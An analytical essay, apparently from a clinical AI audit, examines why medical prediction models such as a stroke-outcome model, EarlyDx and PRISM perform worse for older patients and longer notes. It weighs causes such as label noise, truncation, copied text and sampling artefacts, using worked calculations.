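The stroke model's MAE was 1.32 for patients over 80 and 0.92 for everyone else. The cause must be something that tends to come with age, in the patients, their records or the way the model uses them, because age alone does not make a patient hard to predict. The seven plausible causes call for different remedies. Studies of other models have found similar gaps, and their details help to distinguish the causes.

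### The pattern in other models

In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission to the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data. The model being tested gets what staff had recorded by the time of admission and lists the patient's diagnoses in free text. A second language model counts how many of them match the diagnoses the hospital coded for the visit. The main score is an F1 that counts only coded diagnoses that the admission record clearly supports. Li and colleagues broke this score down by age for four models: the general-purpose models Nemotron-550B and GLM-5.2, the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B, and a version of Qwen3.5-4B that they had trained on visits from the same database.

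| Age | Qwen3.5-4B (trained on the task) | Nemotron-550B | GLM-5.2 | OpenBioLLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 0.802 | 0.492 | 0.476 | 0.246 |
| 41–60 | 0.785 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.176 |
| 61–75 | 0.741 | 0.355 | 0.314 | 0.154 |
| 76 and over | 0.718 | 0.346 | 0.295 | 0.157 |

The decline is monotone in every system except OpenBioLLM, whose score rises from 0.154 to 0.157 in the last band. Li and colleagues call it monotone in every system, but the rise is too small to mean anything. For the three models without special training, the largest drop is between the first two bands, so these models mainly do better for adults under about 40 than for everyone else. The stroke model's error, by contrast, jumped only after 80.

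The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The breakdown has no confidence intervals and covers 2,247 to 2,822 of the 6,975 test visits, depending on the system. Those visits cannot be a representative sample, because Qwen's F1 on the full test set was 0.51, well below its score in every age band. The four systems were tested on largely the same kind of patients, so their results are not independent, but their agreement does suggest that the cause is in the patients or their records rather than in one model.

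*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* describes PRISM, which feeds laboratory values and heart tracings into a medical language model. PRISM answers 1,443 yes/no questions about emergency patients, such as whether they will need intensive care or die within a week. Its AUROC is an average over these questions.

| Age | Patients | AUROC (95% CI) | ECE | Test records with the outcome |
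|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,028 | 0.928 (0.887–0.948) | 0.096 | 27% |
| 40–54 | 1,073 | 0.924 (0.905–0.936) | 0.115 | 42% |
| 55–69 | 1,938 | 0.897 (0.875–0.914) | 0.138 | 52% |
| 70–84 | 1,598 | 0.887 (0.860–0.906) | 0.136 | 57% |
| 85 and over | 719 | 0.868 (0.825–0.892) | 0.173 | 60% |

The paper compares the intervals for 21 pairs of groups, by age, sex and ethnicity, and finds that all overlap except those for patients aged 40 to 54 and patients aged 85 or over. Requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference, as the thrombectomy gap showed. The intervals for the youngest and oldest bands overlap slightly, but the gap of 0.059 between them is about 2.6 standard errors (p of about 0.01). A test for a steady trend across all five bands gives a p-value of roughly 0.0001. These figures are approximate because the intervals are lopsided, but chance is a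 poor explanation for the decline.

An older study shows the same pattern. In *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (2023), Hu, Lui and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 cardiac intensive care patients, 204 of whom developed cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. The AUROC was 0.855 for patients under 59, 0.801 for those aged 59 to 69, 0.775 for those in their seventies and 0.745 for those aged 80 or over. Each test round had only about 13 shock cases per age group, if the cases were evenly spread. If the reported margins are standard errors, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is about 2.3 standard errors.

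All three studies use records from the same Boston hospital, so they cannot show that the pattern holds elsewhere. Only the stroke patients, who are from Stanford, come from another hospital.

### Why PRISM's calibration figures would not hold in a hospital

PRISM's ECE rises from 0.096 in the youngest band to 0.173 in the oldest, but this apparent second age gap comes from a test set with an artificial mix of patients. For each question, the researchers kept every patient with the outcome and randomly drew an equal number without it. They then lost a few records because heart tracings were missing.

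Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. The test keeps all 100 deaths but only 100 of the 900 survivors. Among patients whose real risk is 10%, there are nine survivors for every death, and the test keeps about one of the nine. Half of the patients left in this group therefore died. A model that correctly gave them a risk of 10% would look 40 points too low, and a model that gave them 50% would look perfect. The general rule is

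odds in the test = real odds × (survivors ÷ deaths in the full data)

The sampling also changes the size of errors. In this example, risks of 60% and 70% in the test correspond to real risks of about 14% and 21%, so a 10-point error in the test would be about 6 points on the ward. According to the paper, its ECE should not be read as the calibration of a deployed model.

The comparison between age bands is no more reliable. The researchers balanced each question across all ages combined, and older patients have the outcomes more often, so the share of records with the outcome ranges from 27% to 60% across the bands. A hospital would see much lower rates and could find that the bands rank differently. The AUROC does not have this problem, because dropping survivors at random does not change, on average, how often a patient who died ranks above one who lived.

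### Outcomes that vary more

The MAE may be higher for older patients because their outcomes vary more. One 85-year-old may go home after a stroke and recover, while another with a similar stroke dies of pneumonia a month later. If this is the reason, the median baseline should also do worse for older patients, and the model should beat it by the usual margin.

The stroke study did not report the baseline for patients over 80, but the published figures show how large it would have to be. Across all patients, the model's MAE was about 30% below the baseline of 1.45. For the same improvement on patients over 80, with their MAE of 1.32, the baseline would have to be about 1.9. That is a very wide spread. Equal numbers of patients at each of the seven mRS scores would give a baseline of only

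(3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 7 = 1.71

so the outcomes would have to be concentrated at the two ends of the scale. This is possible if most patients over 80 either recovered well or died. It is also possible that the true gap is smaller: at the lower end of the confidence interval, an MAE of 1.11, a baseline of about 1.6 would be enough. On the central estimate, though, more varied outcomes probably account for only part of the gap, and the model got less out of the summaries of its oldest patients. The unpublished mRS counts for patients over 80 would settle this.

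### A narrower range of risk

AUROC falls when patients in a group have similar risks, and grouping patients by age tends to make their risks more similar because age strongly predicts death and many diseases. A model can rank many pairs of adults correctly by putting the older patient higher, but it has to rely on other predictors when all the patients are over 85.

By the formula for a perfectly calibrated model, the standard deviation of the log-odds would have to fall by about a quarter, from 2.07 to 1.58, to lower PRISM's AUROC from 0.928 to 0.868. For the shock model's drop, it would have to fall by over a third, from 1.50 to 0.93. These figures are rough, especially for PRISM, whose AUROC is an average over many outcomes. That average may cover different outcomes in each age band, since AUROC for death within a day can't be calculated in a band where nobody died that soon.

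The age cut points can exaggerate the effect. Hu and colleagues divided their patients into quarters by age. The youngest quarter spans ages 18 to 58, while each of the others spans only about ten years, so age can help the model rank patients much more in the youngest quarter than in the rest. This may explain some of the drop from 0.855 to 0.801, but not the further fall to 0.745 across the three older quarters, which have nearly equal widths.

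An auditor can test whether a narrower range of risk explains the fall in AUROC with age by running the simulation benchmark of Nieboer and colleagues in each age band. If the simulated AUROC falls as much as the real one, the narrower range can explain the gap. If the simulated AUROC stays level, the model is ranking older patients worse than expected from its predicted risks. The test needs no new patients, but it assumes that the predicted risks are about right within each band, so the auditor has to check calibration first.

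A narrower range of risk cannot explain the results of the stroke study or EarlyDx, because neither MAE nor F1 depends on ranking patients.

### More diagnoses per record

Older patients tend to have more diseases at once. If a model gets each diagnosis right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get every diagnosis right for 80% of patients with one diagnosis but only 11% of those with ten. Perfect matches also became rarer with age in the coding study by Jones and colleagues.

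Li and colleagues offer the same explanation for EarlyDx. They report 1.72 diagnoses per visit for older patients and 1.42 for the youngest, and they argue that this makes exact agreement harder. But their breakdown uses F1, which does not require exact agreement. For lists of diagnoses, it works out as

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (diagnoses the model lists + diagnoses on file)

Qwen lists about 1.2 diagnoses per visit, while the reference lists average 1.42 for the youngest patients and 1.72 for the oldest. If 1.05 of Qwen's diagnoses match at every age, F1 is 2.1 ÷ (1.2 + 1.42) = 0.80 for the youngest patients and 2.1 ÷ (1.2 + 1.72) = 0.72 for the oldest. The observed scores were 0.802 and 0.718. On this account, Qwen is no worse at picking diagnoses for older patients and scores lower only because it lists too few.

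The fit is closer than the assumptions justify. The figure of 1.2 is an average over all ages, and the two counts of diagnoses on file probably include some diagnoses that are left out of the F1 score. Across the whole benchmark, visits average 1.57 coded diagnoses before Li and colleagues remove the unsupported ones and 1.40 afterwards, which is lower than even the youngest group's count. Still, the calculation shows that a modest difference in the number of diagnoses could produce all of Qwen's decline.

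The same explanation does not account for the drop in the other models. The untrained models list between 1.76 and 6 diagnoses per visit. For any list length in that range, Nemotron's F1 would fall from 0.492 to between 0.45 and 0.47 if the number of matches stayed the same, but it fell to 0.346. Something else makes these models worse for older patients, most likely their tendency to copy diagnoses from the record. Li and colleagues found that untrained models recovered 37% to 65% of the diagnoses that appear word for word in the record, but only 3% to 31% of those the model had to infer. An older patient's record contains a long list of past diseases, most of them unrelated to the current visit. A model that copies them into its answer produces more false positives as the history gets longer.

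Nobody has tested whether error rises with age because models copy diagnoses from the patient's history. An audit could count, for each age band, how many diagnoses a model lists and how many of them already appear in the history. If copying is the cause, instructing the model to list only the reasons for the current visit should narrow the gap in error between age bands.

### Frailty and earlier disability missing from the record

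Frailty is a loss of physical reserve, so that a minor illness can have serious consequences. Both frailty and how well a patient managed before falling ill vary widely among people in their eighties and little among people in their forties, and records often contain no direct measure of either.

Leaving out a variable such as prior independence adds error only in groups where it varies. Suppose every 50-year-old with a certain stroke was independent before it and ends at an mRS of 2. Among 85-year-olds with the same stroke, half were independent and also end at 2, and half already needed daily help and end at 5. If the summaries omit prior independence, the best possible prediction has an MAE of 0 for the younger group and 1.5 for the older one. Adding a line about it to each summary could remove that error.

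Hu and colleagues suggest a version of this for their shock model. They think older patients' other diseases were recorded only in clinical notes, while the model mostly used measurements such as heart rate and blood tests. If so, models that read notes should have a smaller age gap, but the evidence for that is mixed. When Anderson and colleagues added ratings from notes to their models, the age gap narrowed for readmission, but a small gap opened for death within a year. The EarlyDx models had earlier diagnoses, home medicines and problem lists from past stays, and the stroke model had whole discharge summaries, yet both studies found worse results for older patients. Missing diseases are therefore unlikely to be the general cause.

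Li and colleagues also checked whether the admission record supports the coded diagnoses less often in some groups. The share of supported diagnoses differed by at most 5 percentage points across any grouping, including age. This is good evidence that older patients' records don't lack information about what is wrong with them, but the records may still lack information about how the patients will recover, which a prognosis needs.

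For the stroke model, a reader could mark which summaries describe the patient's life before the stroke, such as whether they lived alone or walked unaided. If the error for patients over 80 is much smaller when the summary includes this information, then its absence contributes to the error. This comparison is imperfect because staff may write more about social circumstances when a discharge is difficult. A stronger test would add a short statement of disability before the stroke to every summary and run the model again.

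### Few very old patients in the training data

A model trained on few patients over 85 may predict poorly for them. If so, error for this group should keep falling as developers add more of these patients to the training data, as it does in Chen and colleagues' learning curves, and the groups with the fewest training patients should have the highest error.

In most of these studies, a shortage of older patients in the training data does not seem to explain the higher error. Hu and colleagues compared quarters of equal size, so their oldest group was no smaller than the others, although it may have had fewer shock cases. In PRISM, the largest band (55 to 69) scored lower than both younger bands, each of which had little more than half as many patients. These counts are for test patients, but the benchmark's training and test sets come from the same stratified split, so the training proportions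 should be similar. The stroke model was not trained on any stroke patients.

The EarlyDx results are harder to interpret. From the youngest age band to the oldest, F1 fell by 10% for Qwen, which was trained on the hospital's own patients, and by 30% to 38% for the three models that were not. Training on real emergency visits, many of them by older people, may have taught Qwen something about old age that general models lack, or it may only have taught Qwen to keep its lists short. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a learning curve, training the model several times with different numbers of patients over 75 but the same total, and checking whether the oldest group's score changes.

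To protect privacy, the MIMIC-III notes replace any age over 89 with a single placeholder. A model trained on these notes is therefore never trained on a phrase like "93-year-old", though such phrases appear in real hospital notes. Hu and colleagues left out patients over 89, and an AUROC for "80 and over" from data like theirs gives no direct evidence about patients in their nineties.

### Less reliable outcome labels

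Mistakes in recorded outcomes, which raise a group's measured error, can be common in hospital data. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021), doctors reviewed 20 cases in which a language model had predicted diagnoses and procedures. In 60% of the cases, the notes indicated a diagnosis or procedure that the hospital had not coded. In 85%, the model had made at least one prediction that was counted as wrong but that the doctors considered medically reasonable.

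Missing codes should affect older patients more because they have more diagnoses for coders to miss. If coders miss each diagnosis independently 20% of the time, 36% of patients with two diagnoses will have an incomplete list, compared with 74% of patients with six. When a model correctly predicts a missing diagnosis, the audit counts the prediction as an error.

Cleaner labels can change a model's score by more than the gap between age groups. Four clinicians re-rated 1,000 EarlyDx visits, and at least three agreed with the automatic label check in 76% of cases. When Li and colleagues kept only the labels that at least three clinicians had confirmed, Qwen's F1 rose from 0.563 to 0.697. That increase of 0.134 is larger than the F1 gap between Qwen's youngest and oldest patients. Nemotron's F1 rose only from 0.334 to 0.342. These results aren't broken down by age, so it isn't known whether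 cleaner labels would narrow the gap.

The shock model has an age gap even though its labels are better, so poor coding is not the whole explanation. In that study, physicians read patients' charts to decide who had developed shock, and a second physician resolved cases where the first one's decision conflicted with the measurements. Death is hard to record wrongly, so if a model's errors rise with age for coded diagnoses but not for death, unreliable labels become a more likely cause.

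The modified Rankin Scale (mRS) should be checked separately, because raters must judge how well a patient copes, often from what the patient or a relative reports. If the recorded score were off by one point for 30% of patients over 80, a model that predicted every true score correctly would still have a mean absolute error of 0.3 for them. Two trained raters could score the same sample of patients in each age band. If they disagree more often about the older patients, part of the gap in error between age bands comes from the scoring.

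### A model that leans on age

A model may learn that older patients do badly and then apply this to everyone over 80, including those who are fit. Van Aken and colleagues tested for this in a language model they had trained to predict death in hospital from notes available at admission. They took 20 of the notes, changed the stated age in steps from 18 to over 90, left the rest of the text alone and recorded the predicted risk each time.

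The predicted risk rose with age for all 20 patients, which is medically sensible. Risk still varied widely between notes at any given age, so the model was not relying on age alone. But the curves also had medically unexplained peaks at certain ages, which matched ages at which more patients had happened to die in the training data. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that the model follows statistical patterns and not medical reasoning. In the same review, the model did not predict higher risk for a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C). A model that responds to a patient's age but not to a dangerous fever will overestimate the risk for healthy old people and underestimate it for very sick young ones.

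The experiment has other limits besides its small sample of 20 notes. Some of the altered notes describe implausible patients, such as an 18-year-old with decades of heart disease, and the model's response to those may not reflect how it treats real patients. Details such as a nursing home or a hip replacement also indicate age, so changing only the stated age probably understates how much the model uses age. A rise in predicted risk is a fault only if it is larger or smaller than the real effect of age among otherwise similar patients.

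An auditor could test the stroke model more directly by deleting the age from every summary, running the model again and comparing both sets of predictions with the real outcomes. If the MAE for patients over 80 falls, the model was giving age too much weight, and if it rises, the stated age was making those predictions more accurate.

The average signed error is useful here too, but the auditor should split the older patients by something known at the time of prediction, such as stroke severity. If patients over 80 with mild strokes do 1.5 points better than predicted on average, and those with severe strokes do about as well as predicted, the model is probably applying a general expectation about old age to the mild cases. Splitting by outcome would be misleading, because even the best possible model is on average too pessimistic about patients who turned out well.

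### Studies in which older patients do as well or better

Error does not always rise with age. In *EHR2Path*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict what hospital staff will record about a patient in the next hour. The model can simulate a stay hour by hour by using each prediction as input for the next. They ran 500 simulations for each task and divided the patients into three equal age groups of about 170 each.

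| Task and measure | Youngest third | Middle third | Oldest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines given on the ward, F1 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Vital signs recorded in intensive care, F1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Leaving intensive care within 3 days, accuracy | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Death in intensive care within 24 hours, accuracy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Diagnoses at hospital discharge, F1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
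| Diagnoses at emergency department discharge, F1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The oldest third has the best results for medicines and vital signs and slightly worse ones for diagnoses. Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. The 0.07 gap for medicines is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence given the many comparisons in the table. Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that performance is broadly stable, with age making the most difference in predicting which emergency patients the hospital will admit.

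If medicines really are easier to predict for older patients, a likely reason is that these patients take more medicines regularly, so a simulation that repeats the previous day's medicines is right more often. Having more conditions would make a patient's new diagnoses harder to predict but their routine care easier, so whether error rises or falls with age can depend on the task.

The result for deaths is weaker evidence of equal performance across age groups than it appears. The test set was half deaths and half survivors, and the model identified only 16% of the deaths. It predicted survival for nearly everyone, which gives an accuracy a little above 50% in any age group. With accuracy this close to chance, the model could hardly do worse for older patients.

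Dividing patients into thirds can also hide a problem that starts late in life. If Liu and colleagues had used thirds, the oldest 124 of their 372 patients would have been the 83 over 80 and 41 from the band below. Assuming that those 41 had their band's average error, the MAE of the oldest third would have been

(83 × 1.32 + 41 × 0.91) ÷ 124 = 1.18

and the gap to the other patients would have been 0.26 instead of 0.40. EHR2Path could have a similar gap for its very oldest patients that does not appear in the table.

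## Why error can rise with note length

In the stroke audit, the MAE was 0.87 for the quarter of patients with the shortest discharge summaries and 1.09 for the quarter with the longest, though this gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, extra text may make it harder for the model to use the relevant information, in which case a shorter summary of the same patient would give a better prediction. Alternatively, long summaries may only reflect complicated hospital stays, and these patients' outcomes would be hard to predict however short the text was. A hospital can fix errors caused by extra text by changing what the model receives, but this would not help if the patients themselves are hard to predict. Liu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that procedural templates, radiology addenda and narratives from several hospital services dilute the important clues,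 but they did not test this.

### Text that never reaches the model

If a note and its instructions together exceed the model's context window, the software has to leave out some of the text. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, asked open models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. They split the questions into quarters by record length, which ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens.

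| Model | Accuracy, shortest quarter | Accuracy, longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 96.9% | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3% | 40.6% |
| Llama-Poro-2-70B | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama-Poro-2-8B | 74.5% | 0.9% |

The two Poro models, which specialise in Finnish, could not process records as long as those in the last quarter, and their accuracy fell sharply. The strongest models that could process records of that length lost only a few points of accuracy. Some of that loss may not be due to length, because the quarters also differed in their patients and questions, as Saukkoriipi and colleagues point out.

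The stroke figures don't look like a collapse. The longest quarter of summaries starts at 2,843 words, or about 3,800 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb. The real number is probably higher, because the abbreviations, drug names and laboratory values in clinical text split into more tokens. At two tokens per word it would be about 5,700. LLaMA-3-8B has a context window of 8,192 tokens, which also has to hold the instructions and the rationale. If those take 1,000 tokens, the window has room for a summary of about 5,400 words at the usual rate, or 3,600 at two tokens per word, so only the very longest summaries could have lost any text.

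Truncation can explain very little of the 0.22 gap in MAE. The MAE had already reached 1.06 in the third quarter, where every summary was short enough for the model to read in full, so 0.19 of the gap arose without truncation.

Auditors should measure the text that actually reached the model, because the window in the model's documentation is not always the limit that applies. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) describes a clinical system with a budget of 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words. When a record is longer, the software goes through its sections in a fixed order, from the chief complaint to the laboratory results, and includes each one only if all of it fits in the remaining space. A history of 3,500 characters would be dropped completely, while a short medication list could stay in. Patients with long, complicated histories would lose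 them, however large the model's window.

### Splitting a note into pieces

A model with a small window can read a long note in pieces, as ClinicalBERT did in the stroke study. Its 512-token pieces overlapped by 50, so each one started 462 tokens after the one before, and a summary of 3,200 tokens needs

1 + (3,200 − 512) ÷ 462 = 6.8, rounded up to 7 pieces

Splitting loses information in two ways. In training, every piece carries the label of the whole note, so the model learns to associate a page of routine blood results with severe disability. And no single piece may contain both the severity of the stroke and the plan for rehabilitation, so the model never weighs one against the other. Someone also has to choose a rule for merging seven predictions into one, and that rule can create a link between length and error by itself. Suppose the software flags a note if any of its pieces looks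 positive, and that 5% of harmless pieces do. If the pieces are independent,

false alarm rate for a note = 1 − 0.95^(number of pieces)

which is 5% for one piece, 30% for seven and 51% for fourteen.

Parviz, Agius and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Danish Medical Notes*, found signs of this effect when they trained models to recognise severe infections in the notes of blood cancer patients. Notes about infections were longer than other notes. The "any piece" rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of infections caught and the share of other notes cleared) of 83% to 89% across three sets of hospital data. When Parviz and colleagues selected notes without infection that were as long as those with one, this fell to 66% to 72%. The rule had scored well largely because short notes gave it few chances to raise a false alarm.

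A better method was to train a second model to read the whole sequence of pieces. On the same data, it scored 84% to 87% before the lengths were made equal and 84% to 86% after. On separate test data, its score fell from 84% to 85% before to 78% to 83% after. ClinicalBERT's errors could rise with length for this reason alone, but none of this applies to the main stroke model, which reads each summary whole.

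### Facts in the middle of a long text

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known study of long inputs, tested language models on sets of documents in which only one contained the answer to a question. Accuracy was high when that document came first or last and dropped by as much as 20 points when it was in the middle. The design was sound because only the answer's position changed, but the models are now several generations old.

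Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in MedAlign, a set of clinician-written questions about real patient records. Basu located each answer on the record's timeline, divided the timeline into ten equal parts, and compared the accuracy of six models across them. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the answer was 20% to 30% of the way through the timeline and lowest, at 37.6%, when it was 70% to 80% through. Basu concludes that the middle effect is real and large in health records.

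The data do not support that conclusion well. The stretch with the lowest accuracy is not in the middle. When Basu compares answers between 30% and 70% of the way through with all the others, the difference is only 2 points (43.2% against 45.2%). The 21.9-point gap is between the best and the worst of ten figures, and the published confidence intervals for those two imply standard errors of about 6 and 7.5 points. If all ten figures are about that imprecise, chance alone would produce an average gap of

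3.1 × 7 ≈ 22 points

between the highest and lowest, where 3.1 is the expected range of ten random draws in standard errors. The models are also from 2023, and the largest window among them was 32,000 tokens, while the average record had 78,000. And Basu did not move any facts. Answers from different parts of a record are also answers to different questions, so some stretches may simply hold harder ones.

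### Filler and competing facts

Newer experiments separate the amount of text from its content. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tests whether models can look up a value surrounded by other text. With neutral filler, four of five models kept an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, and one of the four did so up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of statements worded like the one with the answer, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a competing value for the same item. A single such statement made the loss 9 to 110 times as large.

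Discharge summaries often contain several values for the same measure. A stroke patient may have one severity score on arrival, another after 24 hours and a third at discharge. The discharge score probably matters most for the outcome three months later, but a model that relies on the arrival score will predict too poor an outcome for a patient who improved quickly. Longer stays produce more of these outdated values. This is a more specific version of the "dilution" that Liu and colleagues suggest, and it is easier to test.

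Some evidence does implicate length itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that, across five models and four tasks, performance falls as inputs grow even when the model has found all the relevant information and the experimenters have removed every distraction. How they remove distractions matters a great deal, though. One common method, masking, blocks the model from attending to certain tokens. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, masking filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Masking therefore seems to reduce accuracy itself, and experiments that rely on it can exaggerate the effect of length. The disagreement isn't settled, since looking up a value is much easier than reasoning from several facts to a prognosis.

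Language models tend to make more errors on very long inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on general documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 points of accuracy at the longer length, though one model lost none. Most models also more often made up answers about things the documents never mentioned. But a long stroke summary is only about 4,000 tokens, an eighth of the shorter length tested. At that length, length alone is unlikely to explain much of the error, and the content of the extra text is a more likely cause.

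### Copied text in clinical records

Much of the extra text in long notes is copied from earlier notes. Clinicians carry the previous note forward and edit it, so a record can repeat the same paragraph many times or keep a statement that is no longer true.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how such text affects current models. (A different team ran the stroke study.) They gave seven open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Llama 4, the records of 300 intensive care patients and had them write the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. They then inserted extra notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record, and compared each model's output with its output on the original. The extra notes were text copied from earlier notes, template boilerplate, or summaries of the earlier notes written by another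 language model. All three kinds were the same length and were inserted in the same places.

Copied text and boilerplate made little difference, even when they doubled the length of the record, but AI-written summaries did harm. At the 50% level, the summaries lowered the accuracy rating of the main model's output by 0.47 points on a five-point scale compared with copied snippets, and by 0.43 compared with boilerplate. This effect was small, about half as large as the variation between two runs on the same record, but a measure of overlap with the clinicians' own text fell for all seven models. To check whether AI wording caused this, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci had the AI rephrase copied notes without changing their content. The rephrasing did no harm, so the content of the summaries mattered. A plausible reason is again competition, here between the existing summary of the stay so far and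 the one the model has to write.

The researchers also tested false statements by adding an unconfirmed diagnosis to a passage as a mere possibility. The main model carried related diagnoses into its summary in about 25% of cases and unrelated ones in about 16%. The usual measures of overall quality did not reflect the change. A doctor who reviewed 24 of the cases thought only 14 of the additions were truly unsupported, but half of those 14 still appeared in the summaries. So repetition may be harmless, but one wrong or outdated line in a copied note can carry over into what the next model writes.

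*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) tests the effect of shortening notes with TRACE, a method that removes repeated text. TRACE cut notes by 12% to 31%, depending on the hospital data. Accuracy in extracting facts stayed about the same, though it should have risen if repetition had been confusing the model. F1 changed by +0.004 (95% CI −0.005 to 0.013) for 276 liver transplant cases and by −0.009 (−0.023 to 0.004) for 100 obstetric cases. Removing random passages of the same total length gave worse results than removing the repeated text.

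Neither experiment tested predictions about a patient's future, so they do not rule out an effect in the stroke study, but they make plain repetition an unlikely cause.

### Long notes from complicated stays

Error can rise with note length even if the model processes every note equally well. A patient who develops pneumonia, moves to intensive care and sees three specialist teams needs a longer summary than one who goes home after four days, and their outcome is also harder to predict.

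Suppose the model's MAE is 0.8 for every patient with a simple stay and 1.3 for every patient with a complicated one, whatever the length of the summary. If 10% of the patients in the shortest quarter had complicated stays, and 50% of those in the longest, then

shortest quarter: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.85

longest quarter: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.05

The gap is 0.20, almost as large as the one in the stroke audit, and shortening the summaries would not reduce it. The shares are invented, but length and illness do go together in the Danish notes, where the infected patients had the longer ones.

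Simple breakdowns by length are hard to interpret. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which tests models on decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology, accuracy fell steadily as records got longer, across four length bands. So did a second model's ratings of how well each answer used the decisive evidence. The models could be reading long records less well, but accuracy also fell as the evidence became more complex, so the longer records may simply contain harder decisions. Comparing patients with equally complicated stays would help, as would a baseline predictor for each band, but hospitals don't record everything that makes a stay complicated.

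### Studies in which longer notes did no harm

In several studies, error stays flat or falls as notes get longer. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists read 77 notes and rate each patient's depression from 1 to 7, then gave GPT-4o the same task. Weighted kappa between the model and the average psychiatrist was 0.72 for notes under the median of 1,007 words and 0.92 for the rest (P = .003). They also tested five other splits, but this difference remains significant at a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083. The median share of copied text was 81%, but kappa did not differ significantly between notes with less of it (0.86) and notes with more (0.81; P = .43). The researchers think short notes give the model too few details. They don't report whether the psychiatrists also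 agreed less with one another on short notes. If the psychiatrists did, part of the gap comes from the ratings rather than the model.

These results do not contradict the stroke audit, because the two studies' notes hardly overlap in length. Three-quarters of the depression notes had fewer than 1,535 words, while the shortest quarter of stroke summaries were those under 1,958 words. Most of the depression notes classed as long would have counted as short in the stroke study.

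Abdalla, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the target specialty of referral notes to estimate per-specialty wait times*, trained simple word-count models to predict which specialty Canadian family doctors were referring patients to. Accuracy was highest for letters of 50 to 100 tokens and lower for those under about 10 or over about 125. A very short letter, such as "Please see John Smith", may give no indication of the specialty. A long letter tends to include old illnesses unrelated to the referral, and a model that only counts words cannot distinguish them from the reason for it.

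Mahbub, Goethert and colleagues (2024), in *Question-answering system extracts information on injection drug use from clinical notes*, found that note length had no notable effect. Their system answers questions by copying out the relevant phrase, and its scores were similar in all four quarters of note length, from 30 to 5,747 words. It reads 512 tokens at a time, but each window starts only 128 tokens after the last, so most sentences appear whole in several windows. The task also suits this method because one sentence usually holds the answer. Mahbub and colleagues had removed some unusually long notes beforehand because they might consist of templates, so the result may not hold for the most bloated records.

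Nghiem, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Patient History from Clinical Text*, had models mark items such as symptoms and past illnesses in 61 outpatient notes. Longer notes had more errors (a correlation of 0.615), but the error rate had almost no correlation with length (0.034, p = 0.80). An auditor who counts errors per note would therefore report a problem with long notes that disappears when errors are divided by the number of items. With only 61 notes, however, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.034 runs from about −0.22 to 0.28, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

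*MedicalBench* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that note length has no meaningful effect on accuracy. When GPT-5 extracted medical concepts, the correlation between note length and accuracy was 0.02, with a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.07. The whole interval is within ±0.1, the benchmark's limit for a negligible correlation. An equivalence test like this can support a claim of no meaningful effect, which a large p-value alone cannot.

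### When more text helps and when it hurts

Longer notes tend to hold more information and also more copied text, a trade-off that Rajaram, Judd and Barber (2025), in *Deep Learning Models to Predict Diagnostic and Billing Codes*, mention but do not test. A small model shows which side should win. Suppose a prediction is right only if the note contains one decisive fact and the language model uses it. The chance that the fact is there rises with length L and levels off, while the chance that nothing distracts the model falls:

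accuracy = (1 − e^(−L ÷ a)) × e^(−L ÷ b)

Here a sets how quickly notes become informative and b how well the model resists distraction. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

L = a × ln(1 + b ÷ a)

If a is 500 words and b is 20,000 (both invented values), accuracy is 62% at 500 words, peaks at 89% at about 1,900 words and falls to 78% at 5,000. An audit of notes shorter than 1,900 words would find that accuracy rises with length, while an audit of longer notes would find the opposite. An audit that covered both ranges but only compared the longer half of the notes with the shorter half could find no difference. For a model ten times less prone to distraction, accuracy would peak at about 3,000 words and still be almost 98% at 5,000. The loss of accuracy on long notes should therefore shrink as models improve, which is consistent with the result for GPT-5.

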